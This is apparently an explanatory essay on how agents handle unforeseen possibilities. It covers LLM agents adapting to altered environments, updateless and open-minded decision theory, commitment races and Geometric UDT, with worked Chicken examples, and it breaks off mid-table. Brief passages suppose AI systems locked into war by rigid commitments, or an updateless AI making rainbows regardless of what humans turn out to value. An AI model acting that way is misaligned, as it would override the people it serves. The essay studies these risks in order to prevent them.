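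One of its tests used the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that did better than the other teams' agents on most measures. It scored each possible move with a formula that included the rents, the odds of each dice roll and the number of properties in a set, and it updated these quantities when it observed a change. The evaluators ran trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. In one game of each trial, they introduced a change they had kept secret from the teams and left it in place. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm earlier in the trial.

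| Change (hardest level) | Trials with a correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| New positions or colour sets for properties | 32% | 82% |
| New values, such as rents | 75% | 62% |
| New classes of objects or actions | 48% | 29% |

The agent rarely detected rearranged boards but won most of those games, possibly because it read much of the board's current state directly, so its formula could be right even when it detected no change. It detected new classes more often, but its win rate fell to 29%, below a competitor's 43%. Its formula could account for new rents but not for new kinds of things, so detecting a new class was not enough for it to work out how to play.

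Some experiments give the agent more help than this. In one test from *RAPid-Learn* (2022), an agent in a world like the video game Minecraft can no longer break trees for logs, but the experimenters add a new action, "scrape plank", to its list. The agent only has to learn what the action does. Other experiments give no help. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a world in which a yellow key opens a door until, without notice, only a blue key does. The agent cannot see the change, so it has to discover it through experience. Eleven learning algorithms recovered as they learned the new rule.

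The most recent experiments test language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) started from successful solutions, looked for an assumption that each relied on, and changed the computer so that the assumption no longer held. For instance, if a solution saved a file in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a new one worked. The instructions did not mention the change. The table gives success rates on one of three sets of tasks for four of the seven models, and the average for all seven.

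| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Average of all seven | 84.1% | 53.4% |

Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted to changes. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the changes and much worse after them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved 11% of the changed tasks after ordinary training and 29% when half of its training tasks contained such changes. This rose to 38% when it also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying.

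### Plans with room for unforeseen branches

All of these agents change their models after a surprise. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, asks how an agent can allow for one beforehand. A decision tree sets out an agent's choices and the events that may follow. Hammond adds points at which an unforeseen branch might open, and calls a tree with such points "enlivened". The agent gives each point a probability η that the branch will open and a single number for what the branch would be worth. The value of going on is then

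(1 − η) × value of the foreseen branch + η × value of the unforeseen branch.

Chess programs do something similar when they stop looking ahead and score the position they have reached. Unlike Karni and Vierø's approach, Hammond's does not require a complete space of conceivable states that already includes every surprise.

Suppose the foreseen branch is worth 10, the unforeseen one −20, and a safe alternative 8. If η is 2%, continuing is worth 9.4, so the agent should continue. If a flag raises η to 10%, continuing is worth 7, so the agent should take the safe alternative. As with the shelter's choice between acting and deferring, someone still has to assign the unforeseen branch its value of −20.

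### What comes with the signal

| Design | Signal of novelty | What the agent still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Arrival in a new state | The value of the state |
| Halpern and colleagues | A successful exploration | The effects of the new action |
| Innes and Lascarides | Contradictory advice or rewards | The missing variable, until the expert names it |
| Singh and colleagues | An unexpected result from a command | The cause, until the agent diagnoses it |
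| Hammond | An outside warning, such as a flag | Any description of the new branch |

In the first two designs, the signal and the new possibility arrive together, so the designs' guarantees do not apply to an agent that has only a flag. Halpern's agent could at most treat a flag as a reason to explore. The expert-guided agents are closer to this case because they can respond to a signal alone by asking a question. But contradictory advice gives them two occasions to compare, whereas a flag picks out only one input. A system with a detector could still ask "what is in this photograph?" and add the answer to its list.

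When Singh and colleagues used the instructions to tell the models what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the models recovered 72% of their lost performance on average, and between 59% and 82% individually. Noticing a change did not always lead the models to adapt. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80% of their attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 79% and revised its strategy in 78%, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed the cause in only 55% and revised its strategy in only 47%.

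These models presumably already had the concept of a read-only folder and were unaware only in Steele and Stefánsson's practical sense. They could therefore diagnose many changes on their own, while the farmer who had never heard of fungus needed someone to tell him about it.

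## What should an updateless agent do when it becomes aware of a new possibility?

A farmer who learns about fungus can change plans. An updateless agent has a reason not to, because much of its plan's value comes from keeping to it whatever happens. But if the prior behind the plan left out fungus, the plan is only the best one for a world without fungus.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, compares two responses. A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores the new possibility and carries on with its plan. An open-mindedly updateless agent revises its prior to include the possibility, then follows the policy it now thinks it should have chosen at the start.

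Closed-mindedness sometimes doesn't determine what an agent should do. If a player learns halfway through a board game that the rules forbid the next move in her plan, the plan doesn't specify what to do instead. Macé and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since the agent could be open-minded in such cases or follow the closest plan that is still possible.

### Why an agent might commit too early

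An agent could avoid the problem by thinking of everything relevant before settling on a policy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains why it might commit sooner. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. Agents that care only about consequences give in to commitments they have learned about, so each wants to commit before the others do. But if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

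*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example with two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for fair division, and the other uses a different formula. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Becoming updateless is like making many such commitments at once. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he had no way to make this binding.

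Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems under this pressure will commit before they have thought of possibilities such as the ideas of fairness that other parties might hold. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions getting AI systems to think about open-minded decision theory as a possible addition to the Center's other work on bargaining.

### Chicken against a perfect predictor

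In the version of Chicken that Macé and colleagues analyse, Alice plays against a predictor. The predictor moves first, but it knows how Alice would respond to each move and chooses its best reply to her whole policy. Alice's best outcome is to dare while the predictor swerves, which gives her a payoff of 0. She gets −1 if she swerves when the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

If the predictor has already dared, Alice does better by swerving. But if her policy is to dare even then, the predictor foresees that daring would lead to a crash, so it swerves and she gets 0. Against this normal kind of predictor, her best policy is always to dare.

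Suppose there is also a "crazy" type of predictor that dares regardless of Alice's policy. It need not be irrational, since it might want a crash or have committed to daring out of some principle of fairness. Let *p* be the prior probability that Alice faces this type.

- If she always dares, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so the policy is worth (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*.
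- If she swerves when dared, a normal predictor foresees this and dares, as a crazy one does anyway, so the policy is worth −1.

She should therefore swerve when dared if *p* is more than 1/10.

The difficulty comes when Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She plans to always dare and is certain that the predictor will swerve, but it dares. Macé and colleagues assume that this surprise makes her think of the crazy type, although she might instead suspect that her senses are deceiving her. She must now choose whether to dare, as she planned, or swerve.

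### The prior she should have had

An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had when it first became updateless, given everything it can now conceive of. Alice cannot get this prior by conditioning, so she has to write a new one.

Macé and colleagues leave open how Alice should do this. One option they find attractive is for the agent to have general principles that assign a prior to any awareness state, and to reapply them each time its awareness grows. A principle of indifference would give each type of opponent a probability of one half, though they call this example unrealistic. Alice might do better to think about how her opponents came to be as they are, since evolution could have made some of them like crashing.

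The agent must not condition its new prior on the fact that the predictor has just dared. This distinguishes an open-minded agent from one that updates in the ordinary way. The table shows the difference for two values of *p*, with expected values calculated under the new prior.

| Agent | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares (−0.5) | Dares (−5) |
| Open-minded | Dares (−0.5) | Swerves (−1) |
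| Conditions on the predictor's move | Swerves (−1) | Swerves (−1) |

The agent that conditions always swerves, because once the predictor has dared, swerving gets it −1 and daring gets it −10. Open-minded Alice dares when *p* is 0.05, even though she will crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved, so this one must be crazy. She accepts the crash because the same policy would have got her 0 against the other 95% of predictors. She is still updateless, and has changed only the prior she uses to judge policies.

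Macé and colleagues call this version ex-ante optimal. Each time the agent's awareness grows, it adopts the prior it should have had and follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

### How a normal predictor can exploit her

In an ordinary decision problem, Alice's policy would need only two entries, one for seeing the predictor swerve and one for seeing it dare. When her awareness can change, it needs a third:

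1. The predictor has swerved, and she has thought only of the normal type.
2. The predictor has dared, and she has thought only of the normal type.
3. The predictor has dared, and she has thought of both types.

The predictor knows all three entries. If Alice would dare in every case, a normal predictor swerves and she never thinks of the crazy type. But if *p* is more than 1/10, she would swerve in the third case, so a normal predictor dares. This makes her think of the crazy type, and she swerves even though the predictor is normal.

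Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some adversary does best by increasing the agent's awareness, and if the policies the agent then prefers do worse against this adversary than the ones it preferred before, judged by the new prior. Alice meets both conditions, because her new policy gets −1 against a normal predictor and her old one would have got 0.

They also define an unexploitable version of open-mindedness. Such an agent revises its policy as before, unless the revision would make it exploitable. In that case, it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew. In this game it always dares. Normal predictors cannot exploit it, but crazy ones crash into it, and when *p* is one half its policy is worth −5 instead of −1.

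Nobody can design an agent that always has both properties. When *p* is more than 1/10 and the predictor has dared, Alice can dare, which is not optimal by her new prior, or swerve, which lets normal predictors exploit her. Swerving costs her 1 against a normal predictor and saves her 9 against a crazy one, so its net benefit is

9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1,

which is positive exactly when *p* exceeds 1/10.

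Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal version. They think the unexploitable version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, which is only one kind of loss. The payoffs support this view, because the −1 for swerving already includes everything Alice loses to exploitation. If she endorses her new prior and is unwilling to follow a policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept that some adversaries will exploit her.

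### Objections and replies

One reader of their essay objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, because the player who cannot back down wins in Chicken. On this view, Alice should include a catch-all for unknown opponents in her prior, then make the best commitment and keep it. The reply was that a catch-all is a good idea and might prevent some bad commitments. But after thinking of the crazy type, Alice would still have to decide whether to judge her commitment by her old prior or by the one she should have had.

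Another reader thought commitment races would return in a new form. Agents could adopt outlandish strategies so that others became aware of them, revised their priors and gave in. A threat would work on an open-minded agent because hearing it would make the agent aware of opponents who carry out such threats. A defender of the proposal replied that if Alice had known of the crazy type from the start, she would have chosen to swerve when dared, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. So her late discovery leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. An open-minded agent also has less reason to fear further thought, because it can commit now and still correct the commitment when it thinks of something new.

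This reply works only if the adversary reveals everything relevant. Suppose after the predictor dares, Alice assigns 20% probability to predictors that dare whatever her policy is. She assumes all of them would crash into her, so she values always daring at −2 and swerves. But suppose three in five of these predictors are bluffers who would swerve at the last moment. Had she thought of bluffers, she would have put the probability of a crash at 8% and the value of always daring at −0.8, and she would have dared. An adversary that is a normal predictor can therefore leave her worse off than she would be with either her original ignorance or full awareness, by making her aware of crazy predictors but not of bluffers.

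A third objection concerned the prior itself. To reconstruct it, Alice must remove what she has learned from observation and keep what she has worked out by reasoning, and it is not clear that anyone can separate the two. If she first hears of a mathematical claim together with its proof, what probability should she have given it beforehand? Every decision theory that needs priors over mathematical claims has this problem, but an open-minded agent faces it again each time its awareness grows.

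### A prior too broad to learn from

Abram Demski gives a separate argument for revision in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. Suppose that Omega from the counterfactual mugging returns every week and asks for another $100, always based on the same coin toss. According to the prior, each week's offer is as good as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a coin outcome that did not happen.

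A second example shows that an updateless agent may behave badly even in the problem it was designed for. Suppose its prior gives a probability of one half to living in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. Like No-mega, which pays agents who would refuse Omega, the lizards make refusing the better policy if their reward is large enough. The agent then refuses Omega however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth, because it doesn't condition on that evidence.

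Agents need broad priors to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior is likely to include many worlds with strange demands, like Lizard World. Unlike the crazy predictor, which was missing from the prior, Lizard World was there all along and had too much weight. Demski's argument therefore supports changing the prior even when the agent's awareness has not grown.

Demski considers a remedy called Eventual Learning. At time *t*, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) increases without limit. Suppose *f*(*t*) is half of *t*, and Omega reveals the result of its single coin toss in week 10. The agent stops paying in week 20, when the beliefs it uses include the result. But if Omega tosses a new coin every week, those beliefs never include the latest result, so the agent keeps paying. It eventually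 accepts each fact and still gets the benefit of updatelessness in new cases. Demski uses the rule mainly to show how badly a standard updateless agent can fail to learn, and does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

Demski then imagines a critic who says that an updateless agent departs from what looks best locally only when its prior gives it a good reason. The critic adds that an agent must trust its own prior, and that an agent that updates would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that such a reason is good only if the prior describes reality well, and that nobody had proved that updateless agents would not rewrite themselves.

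In a further example, engineers want an AI system to use the prior that humans have, and have narrowed it down to two candidates. An updateless system that gave each candidate a probability of one half might act disastrously by the standards of the correct one, even though it could easily find out which was correct. The critic concedes that this system should update on what it finds. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they too are still working out which prior they endorse. He accepts that this requires some sense in which a prior can be right or wrong that goes beyond accuracy.

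### When an agent would leave itself alone

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) supplies the missing proof. It examines when an agent has no wish to modify itself, starting with an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once, in a world where payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. In this setting, any policy that involves self-modification has the same outward behaviour as some policy that doesn't. The two therefore have the same expected value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

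They prove a similar result for an agent that chooses one action at a time, but it needs stronger assumptions because such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and must press one again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too.

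These theorems answer only half of Demski's doubt. Expected values in them are calculated from the agent's own prior, so they show that the agent will be content with its design even if that prior is terrible. Demski and colleagues raise this problem for agents with limited computing power. Such an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has had no time to think, and there is little reason to do what would have seemed best under those beliefs.

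They use a version of Omega's game to show how an updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Omega tosses a biased coin, with all biases equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees some practice tosses. This time Omega asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails.

- **Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw.** Paying is then worth −$10 × *h* + $100 × (1 − *h*), where *h* is the estimated probability of heads, so the agent should pay if *h* is below 10/11. After ten practice heads in a row, *h* is 11/12 and it should refuse.
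- **Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible run of practice tosses.** The agent should then pay even after ten heads in a row, as if the coin were fair, because its willingness to pay in that case adds to its winnings in all the others.

An updateless agent generally acts as if it had updated on an observation when its choice after that observation barely affects the probability or value of the other branches. A broad prior does harm when branches are linked, for example when the lizards care what the agent does on Earth. Demski and colleagues have not yet worked out which conditions on a limited agent's prior would keep its early mistakes from mattering.

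### Letting hypotheses bargain

"In Defense of Open-Minded UDT" also raises the idea of letting the branches bargain with each other. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will visit five times using the same coin toss, and the agent maximises the product of its final wealth if the coin lands heads and its final wealth if it lands tails.

| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
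|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

It pays twice and then stops, because each further payment takes a larger share of what the tails branch has left.

Demski turned this idea into a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025), partly to model open-minded updatelessness explicitly. Its main example is an AI system that doesn't know whether humans value puppies or rainbows, gives each a probability of one half, and will find out soon after engineers switch it on. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100, and if humans value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90. Nothing else has value. The right-hand column of the table adds the assumption that value under each hypothesis also depends on what the system would have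 done had the other hypothesis been true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

| Policy | Expected value | Expected value with nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

Ordinarily, the updateless system learns what humans value and acts on it, but with nosy neighbours it makes rainbows regardless of what it learns.

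Geometric UDT prevents this by starting from a default policy, the one an agent would follow if it updated in the ordinary way. It then picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that default. By default, the system makes whatever humans turn out to value, which gives the puppy hypothesis a score of 90 and the rainbow hypothesis a score of 100. In this example, any change that raises one score lowers the other, so the system keeps the default and never ignores what humans want. In other cases, both scores could rise. If each hypothesis's values depended more on what happened in the other's world than in its own, both could gain if the system served each one's values in the other's world.

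The resulting policy is still the best under some prior, but that prior may differ from the one the agent started with. In this example, the policy is among the best if the puppy hypothesis has a probability of 100/190, or about 0.53, because every policy in the right-hand column then scores about 94.7. Demski calls the agent's original probabilities its honest prior and the adjusted ones a fair prior.

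A commenter objected that if both hypotheses care equally about every world, the system should make only rainbows, which yield more. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds fully described what humans want. If humans have definite values but do not know what they are, making only rainbows risks a catastrophe that the system could easily avoid. The choice between the two policies then depends on whether an agent should maximise its own estimate of value or seek a guarantee about whatever the true values are.

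The proposal also has a technical problem when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, because no policy can benefit both. Any policy that leaves every hypothesis at least as well off then has a product of gains of zero, so the system has no reason to choose improvements that would help all the other hypotheses. Demski notes that this is likely to be common when engineers use machine learning to generate a very broad set of hypotheses. Geometric UDT also considers only hypotheses that someone has already listed. It could keep Alice from giving the crazy type too little weight, but only if she had already thought of that type.

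### Planning for awareness growth in advance

Alice did not expect her awareness to grow, but many people do expect this before big decisions. The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that the principles of rational choice cannot guide someone deciding whether to have a child, because nobody can know what being a parent is like before becoming one. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, describe such a person as aware that she has not thought of all the possible outcomes. They represent the outcomes she has missed with a catch-all, and argue that she can still choose rationally if she can put a value on the catch-all.

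Their proposal is that she should defer to a future self who is more aware but otherwise no less enlightened. If she is certain that her awareness will grow, expects her probabilities for the listed events and the catch-all to stay the same, and doesn't mind which values she ends up with, then

v(outcome) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(outcome),

where v is her present valuation and each vᵢ⁺ is one that she might have later. Her present value for an outcome is the average of the values that she might later give it, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

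Suppose she values remaining childless at 0. She assigns probability 0.8 to the outcomes of parenthood she can describe, which she values at 5 on average, and 0.2 to the catch-all. She thinks there is a 70% chance that she will come to value the unlisted outcomes at 10 and a 30% chance that she will value them at −40. Their present value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so having a child is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3, and she should have one.

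The answer can change if she expects her probabilities to change as well. Suppose she will give the unlisted outcomes a probability of 0.05 if they turn out to be good and 0.55 if they turn out to be bad. Their average probability is still 0.2, but their contribution falls from −1 to 0.7 × 0.05 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.55 × 40 = −6.25, so having a child is now worth −2.25. Steele and Stefánsson's more general principle covers such cases by averaging the product of each outcome's probability and value.

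Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can assign probabilities to their own future values in this way by learning from similar decisions, including their own and those of others who have already made the change. Someone who has changed careers several times may have found that some surprises were moderately good and others moderately bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer such evidence to Grant and Quiggin's assumption that surprises are bad, and regard a general attitude to the unknown, as in Karni and Vierø's theory, as a last resort. They concede that their principle may rarely apply, because the agent must already have some idea of what her future values could be.

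An open-minded updateless agent shows a similar deference when it lets its more aware self choose the prior. This raises the question of whether it should ever make itself closed-minded instead, which Macé and colleagues leave for future work because their framework doesn't represent an agent's beliefs about its own later beliefs. They suggest three possible reasons for doing so:

- Open-mindedness may take more computing power.
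- Further thought may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse.
- Other agents may respond differently to a closed-minded agent, perhaps because they can simulate its policy more easily and so find its commitments more credible.

Steele and Stefánsson's principle addresses the second reason, since the agent defers only to versions of itself that are no less enlightened. It does not address the third, because an agent in a commitment race could expect its more aware self to judge policies better and still gain by restricting what that self can choose.

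## Can a flag alone justify revising an updateless agent's policy?

Alice's surprise led her to a specific idea, the crazy predictor, and she could ask how common such predictors are and what they do. An agent with only a detector's flag has to decide whether the thought that something is missing, with no idea what, is enough reason to replace a policy it meant to keep. The published definitions of open-minded updatelessness describe agents that discover a particular possibility, so applying them to a flag alone extends them to a new case.

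### When the policy already has a branch for flags

Suppose the shelter's program is updateless and its prior includes a catch-all. One photograph in 100 shows something unlisted, and the detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. Filing a listed animal scores 1, filing anything else scores −10, and deferring to staff scores 0.5. The program sees either a flag or no flag, and in each case it can file or defer, so it has four policies to choose from.

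| If no flag | If flag | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| File | File | 0.89 |
| File | Defer | 0.965 |
| Defer | File | 0.425 |
| Defer | Defer | 0.50 |

The program picks the second policy before it sees any photographs. When a flag arrives, it defers, and it has nothing to revise.

Wei Dai's original updateless theory works in much the same way. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai describes an agent that starts with a list of programs that might describe its world and preferences about how each should run. When it receives an input, it works out how the programs would run under each possible output, then gives the output with the best expected result. It never sets a program's probability to zero and rescales the others, though it can ignore a program for the moment if the choice of output for this input makes no difference to that program. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless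 Decision Theory*, sets out a later version that is closer to the table. The agent calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, keeps the best one, f*, and answers any input X with f*(X). A flag is another input, so f* already includes a response to it.

Such an agent can still behave like an ordinary learner. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent must state the probability that each ball drawn will be red. The best policy is to answer with the share of red balls left, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Conditioning gives the same answers because the order of the balls doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The photographs at the shelter don't depend on the policy either, so following the branch for a flag there gives the same result as updating on the flag.

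Dai suggests that the agent's list should by default include every mathematical structure, since nobody can rule out that all of them exist. Dai also assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for judging what its choices would lead to, but leaves its design as an open problem. Even with every structure on its list, a limited agent might never have worked out that some of them contain crazy drivers, and it would then be unaware of those drivers in Steele and Stefánsson's practical sense.

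In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) agrees that putting more considerations into the prior helps, but replies that "eventually your prior needs to end". Soto expects it to end long before an agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

A defender of fixed policies might say that the fault lies with the designers for leaving out a catch-all, not with the decision theory. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) discusses a similar defence of standard decision theory. He retells a case in which Satan offers Eve an apple in infinitely many pieces. She will lose her place in Eden only if she takes infinitely many of them. Each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself to stop.

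Meacham answers that this only describes what would happen in a different situation. People would also do better if they were omniscient, but that does not excuse a theory whose advice is bad for people who are not. Similarly, an agent without a catch-all needs advice that works for the prior it has.

### When the flag is the first hint of a gap

If the prior has no catch-all, a flag might lead the agent to think for the first time that something is missing. That thought counts as awareness growth, so an open-minded agent would revise its prior. This can apparently happen only once, because the new prior includes a catch-all. The agent can then treat the next flag as an ordinary observation and follow its new policy's branch for that flag.

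An agent may keep several lists, however. One flag might make Alice suspect that she has overlooked some types of driver, and a later flag might make her suspect that she has overlooked some outcomes, such as hitting a pedestrian. She could add a catch-all to each list once. If the first flag made her think that any of her lists might be incomplete, later flags would give her no new catch-alls to add.

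Some agents never suspect that their model is incomplete. Suppose the shelter's engineers told the program that flags mean dirt on the lens and gave it a branch for cleaning the lens. The program has a response to every flag, so it could keep cleaning the lens without suspecting that its list of animals is missing some.

The usual argument for open-mindedness gives only limited support to revising a policy on a flag alone. Replying to a reader of *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé and colleagues argued that an agent like Alice loses no expected value when she revokes her commitment. When she commits, she recognises that she isn't fully aware, and she defers to a later self who knows more. But an agent that recognises this already believes something is missing, so a flag alone cannot give it that belief. Its later self knows more in the relevant sense only after learning what was missing.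 The argument is therefore stronger for an agent that can name the new possibility.

### Chicken with an unnamed type

Suppose again that Alice has thought only of the normal predictor, plans to dare whatever happens, and then sees the predictor dare. The predictor's dare works like a flag, since her model gave it a probability of zero. This time no explanation occurs to her, and she can only conclude that she has left some type of driver off her list.

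She can't condition on an event of probability zero, so she needs a new prior first. Let *q* be the prior probability she should have given to unlisted types, and let *r* be the chance that such a type dares regardless of her policy. Assume it otherwise acts like the normal predictor.

- If she always dares, she crashes only into unlisted types that dare regardless, so the policy is worth −10*qr*.
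- If she swerves when the predictor dares, every predictor dares, so the policy is worth −1.

She should therefore swerve if *qr* is more than 1/10, which is the earlier result with *qr* in place of *p*. The table shows two cases in which *r* is 0.5.

| | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| *qr* | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Value of always daring | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Value of swerving when the predictor dares | −1 | −1 |
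| Open-minded agent | Dares | Swerves |
| Agent that conditions the new prior on the dare | Swerves | Swerves |

As in the original game, the agent that conditions swerves under any prior for which *qr* is positive. At *q* = 0.1 this is a mistake under the new prior, because normal predictors foresee the swerve and dare, so the agent loses 1 in every game instead of 10 in one game out of 20. Open-minded Alice revises her prior whether *q* is 0.1 or 0.3, but changes her action only when it is 0.3.

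*q* should be Alice's prior, her probability before seeing the flag. In an earlier example, a flag raised the probability of something unlisted from 1% to 16%. Suppose Alice has a detector like this one for drivers, and *r* is 0.8. Her prior is 1%, so *qr* is 0.008 and she should dare. It is easy to use 16% instead, which makes *qr* 0.128 and leads her to swerve. That is a mistake because the 16% already includes the evidence of the flag. The detector's error rates can help her work out what each policy would lead to, but they don't change *q*.

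The rule also depends on assumptions about the unlisted types. If they all drive trucks, her payoff from a crash might be −40. Always daring would then be worth −2 at *q* = 0.1, so she should swerve. Alternatively, the unlisted types that dared may have done so only to punish drivers who never give way. They would swerve for a driver who was willing to swerve, so being willing to swerve would get her 0 against them, and the threshold for *qr* would fall from 1/10 to 1/11. The dare she saw is compatible with all of these types.

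Even so, the dare gives Alice more information than most flags would. She knows that the unlisted type dared when she expected it to swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* counts a predictor as crazy even if it dares by mistake or because it wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve, so she has come close to describing the crazy type. A flag on a photograph doesn't indicate whether the missing possibility makes the old policy better or worse. One commenter on Soto's essay, discussing whether an agent should keep following an open-minded policy, argued that believing the policy harmful without a specific reason would be arbitrary. The same argument could defend an old policy after a flag that gives no further information.

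### Never revising

An agent that never revises keeps the strategic advantage of its commitment, and nobody can persuade it to abandon its plan. It loses nothing at *q* = 0.1 and half a point per game at *q* = 0.3, measured by the prior it should have had.

Whether the agent should care about that prior depends on what justifies following a plan in the first place. Meacham proposes a rule called cohesive decision theory, which chooses the act that belongs to the best overall strategy by the agent's initial beliefs and values. The value of a strategy CS is

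Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds, ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w if the agent follows CS, and iu(w) is the initial utility of w. This is close to an updateless policy, and Meacham considers three meanings of "initial":

- **The agent's actual first beliefs.** Alice's first beliefs left out unlisted types, so she should always dare.
- **The beliefs she ought to have with no evidence at all.** If these give *q* = 0.3, she should have planned to swerve from the start, and the flag only helps her notice her mistake.
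- **The initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.** Her answer then depends on how much weight that person would give to unlisted types.

Meacham finds the first meaning uncomfortable because favouring an agent's first beliefs over, say, its last seems arbitrary. He finds the second more attractive, but only the first gives a general reason never to revise.

Meacham also separates two senses of binding. In one, people have an extra option that fixes what happens later, such as throwing out the steering wheel. In the other, they have the willpower to carry out a plan. If Alice has thrown out the wheel, she cannot swerve, whatever she concludes from the flag. But if only her decision rule keeps her to the plan, she can still ask whether that rule is right for someone who has just found a gap in her prior.

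### Revising at the first flag

An agent could instead revise once, when a flag first makes it think that something is missing. The detector in the shelter example flags about 5.9% of photographs, so the first flag arrives after about 17 photographs on average, and the chance of seeing none in the first 100 is about 0.2%. The agent would therefore revise very early, and usually because of a false alarm.

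False alarms do little harm here. The agent loses only the effort of revising, because the new prior is the one it should have had before any flag, whether or not the flag was right. Even if Alice misperceived what happened and the predictor really swerved, her list of drivers may still be incomplete, and she may be right to add a catch-all.

But if nearly every system will revise within its first hundred photographs, and the result doesn't depend on the flag, engineers might as well add the catch-all before they switch the system on. They would get the same policy without a period in which the system treats its list as complete. That period could matter a lot to an agent in Alice's position, who might have only one game. The system should therefore have a catch-all from the start, and revising at the first flag only repairs its omission.

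Choosing *q* and *r* is harder. The agent can use anything it knew when it became updateless. If Alice had met 200 drivers by then, and 20 had behaved in ways she could not explain, she might set *q* at 0.1. She shouldn't include in this count the driver who has just dared.

She doesn't have to know *q* and *r* exactly, because the value of always daring depends only on the average of *qr*. If she thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and *r* is 0.5, the average is 0.1 and the two policies are equally good. But she has to average the products, not *q* and *r* separately. Suppose *r* is 0.1 if *q* is 0.1, and 0.9 if *q* is 0.3. The separate averages are still 0.2 and 0.5, but the average of *qr* is (0.01 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.14, so she should swerve.

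### Searching before revising

A flag could also start a search, and the agent could keep its old policy until the search identifies a specific possibility. Macé and colleagues' definitions would then apply unchanged, and the search might show how the new type behaves.

Suppose *q* is 0.3, and *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Without a search, the average of *qr* is 0.15, and Alice's best policy is to swerve, which is worth −1. Now suppose she can search after a dare, the search reveals *r*, and a normal predictor can foresee how the search will end. If *r* is 0.1, she dares, which is worth −0.3. If *r* is 0.9, she swerves, which is worth −1. The average is −0.65, so a search that always finishes in time is worth 0.35 to her.

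If the search might not finish before the cars meet, it matters what she does when it doesn't.

| Chance that the search finishes in time | Keeps the old policy and dares if it does not | Swerves if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.65 | −0.65 |
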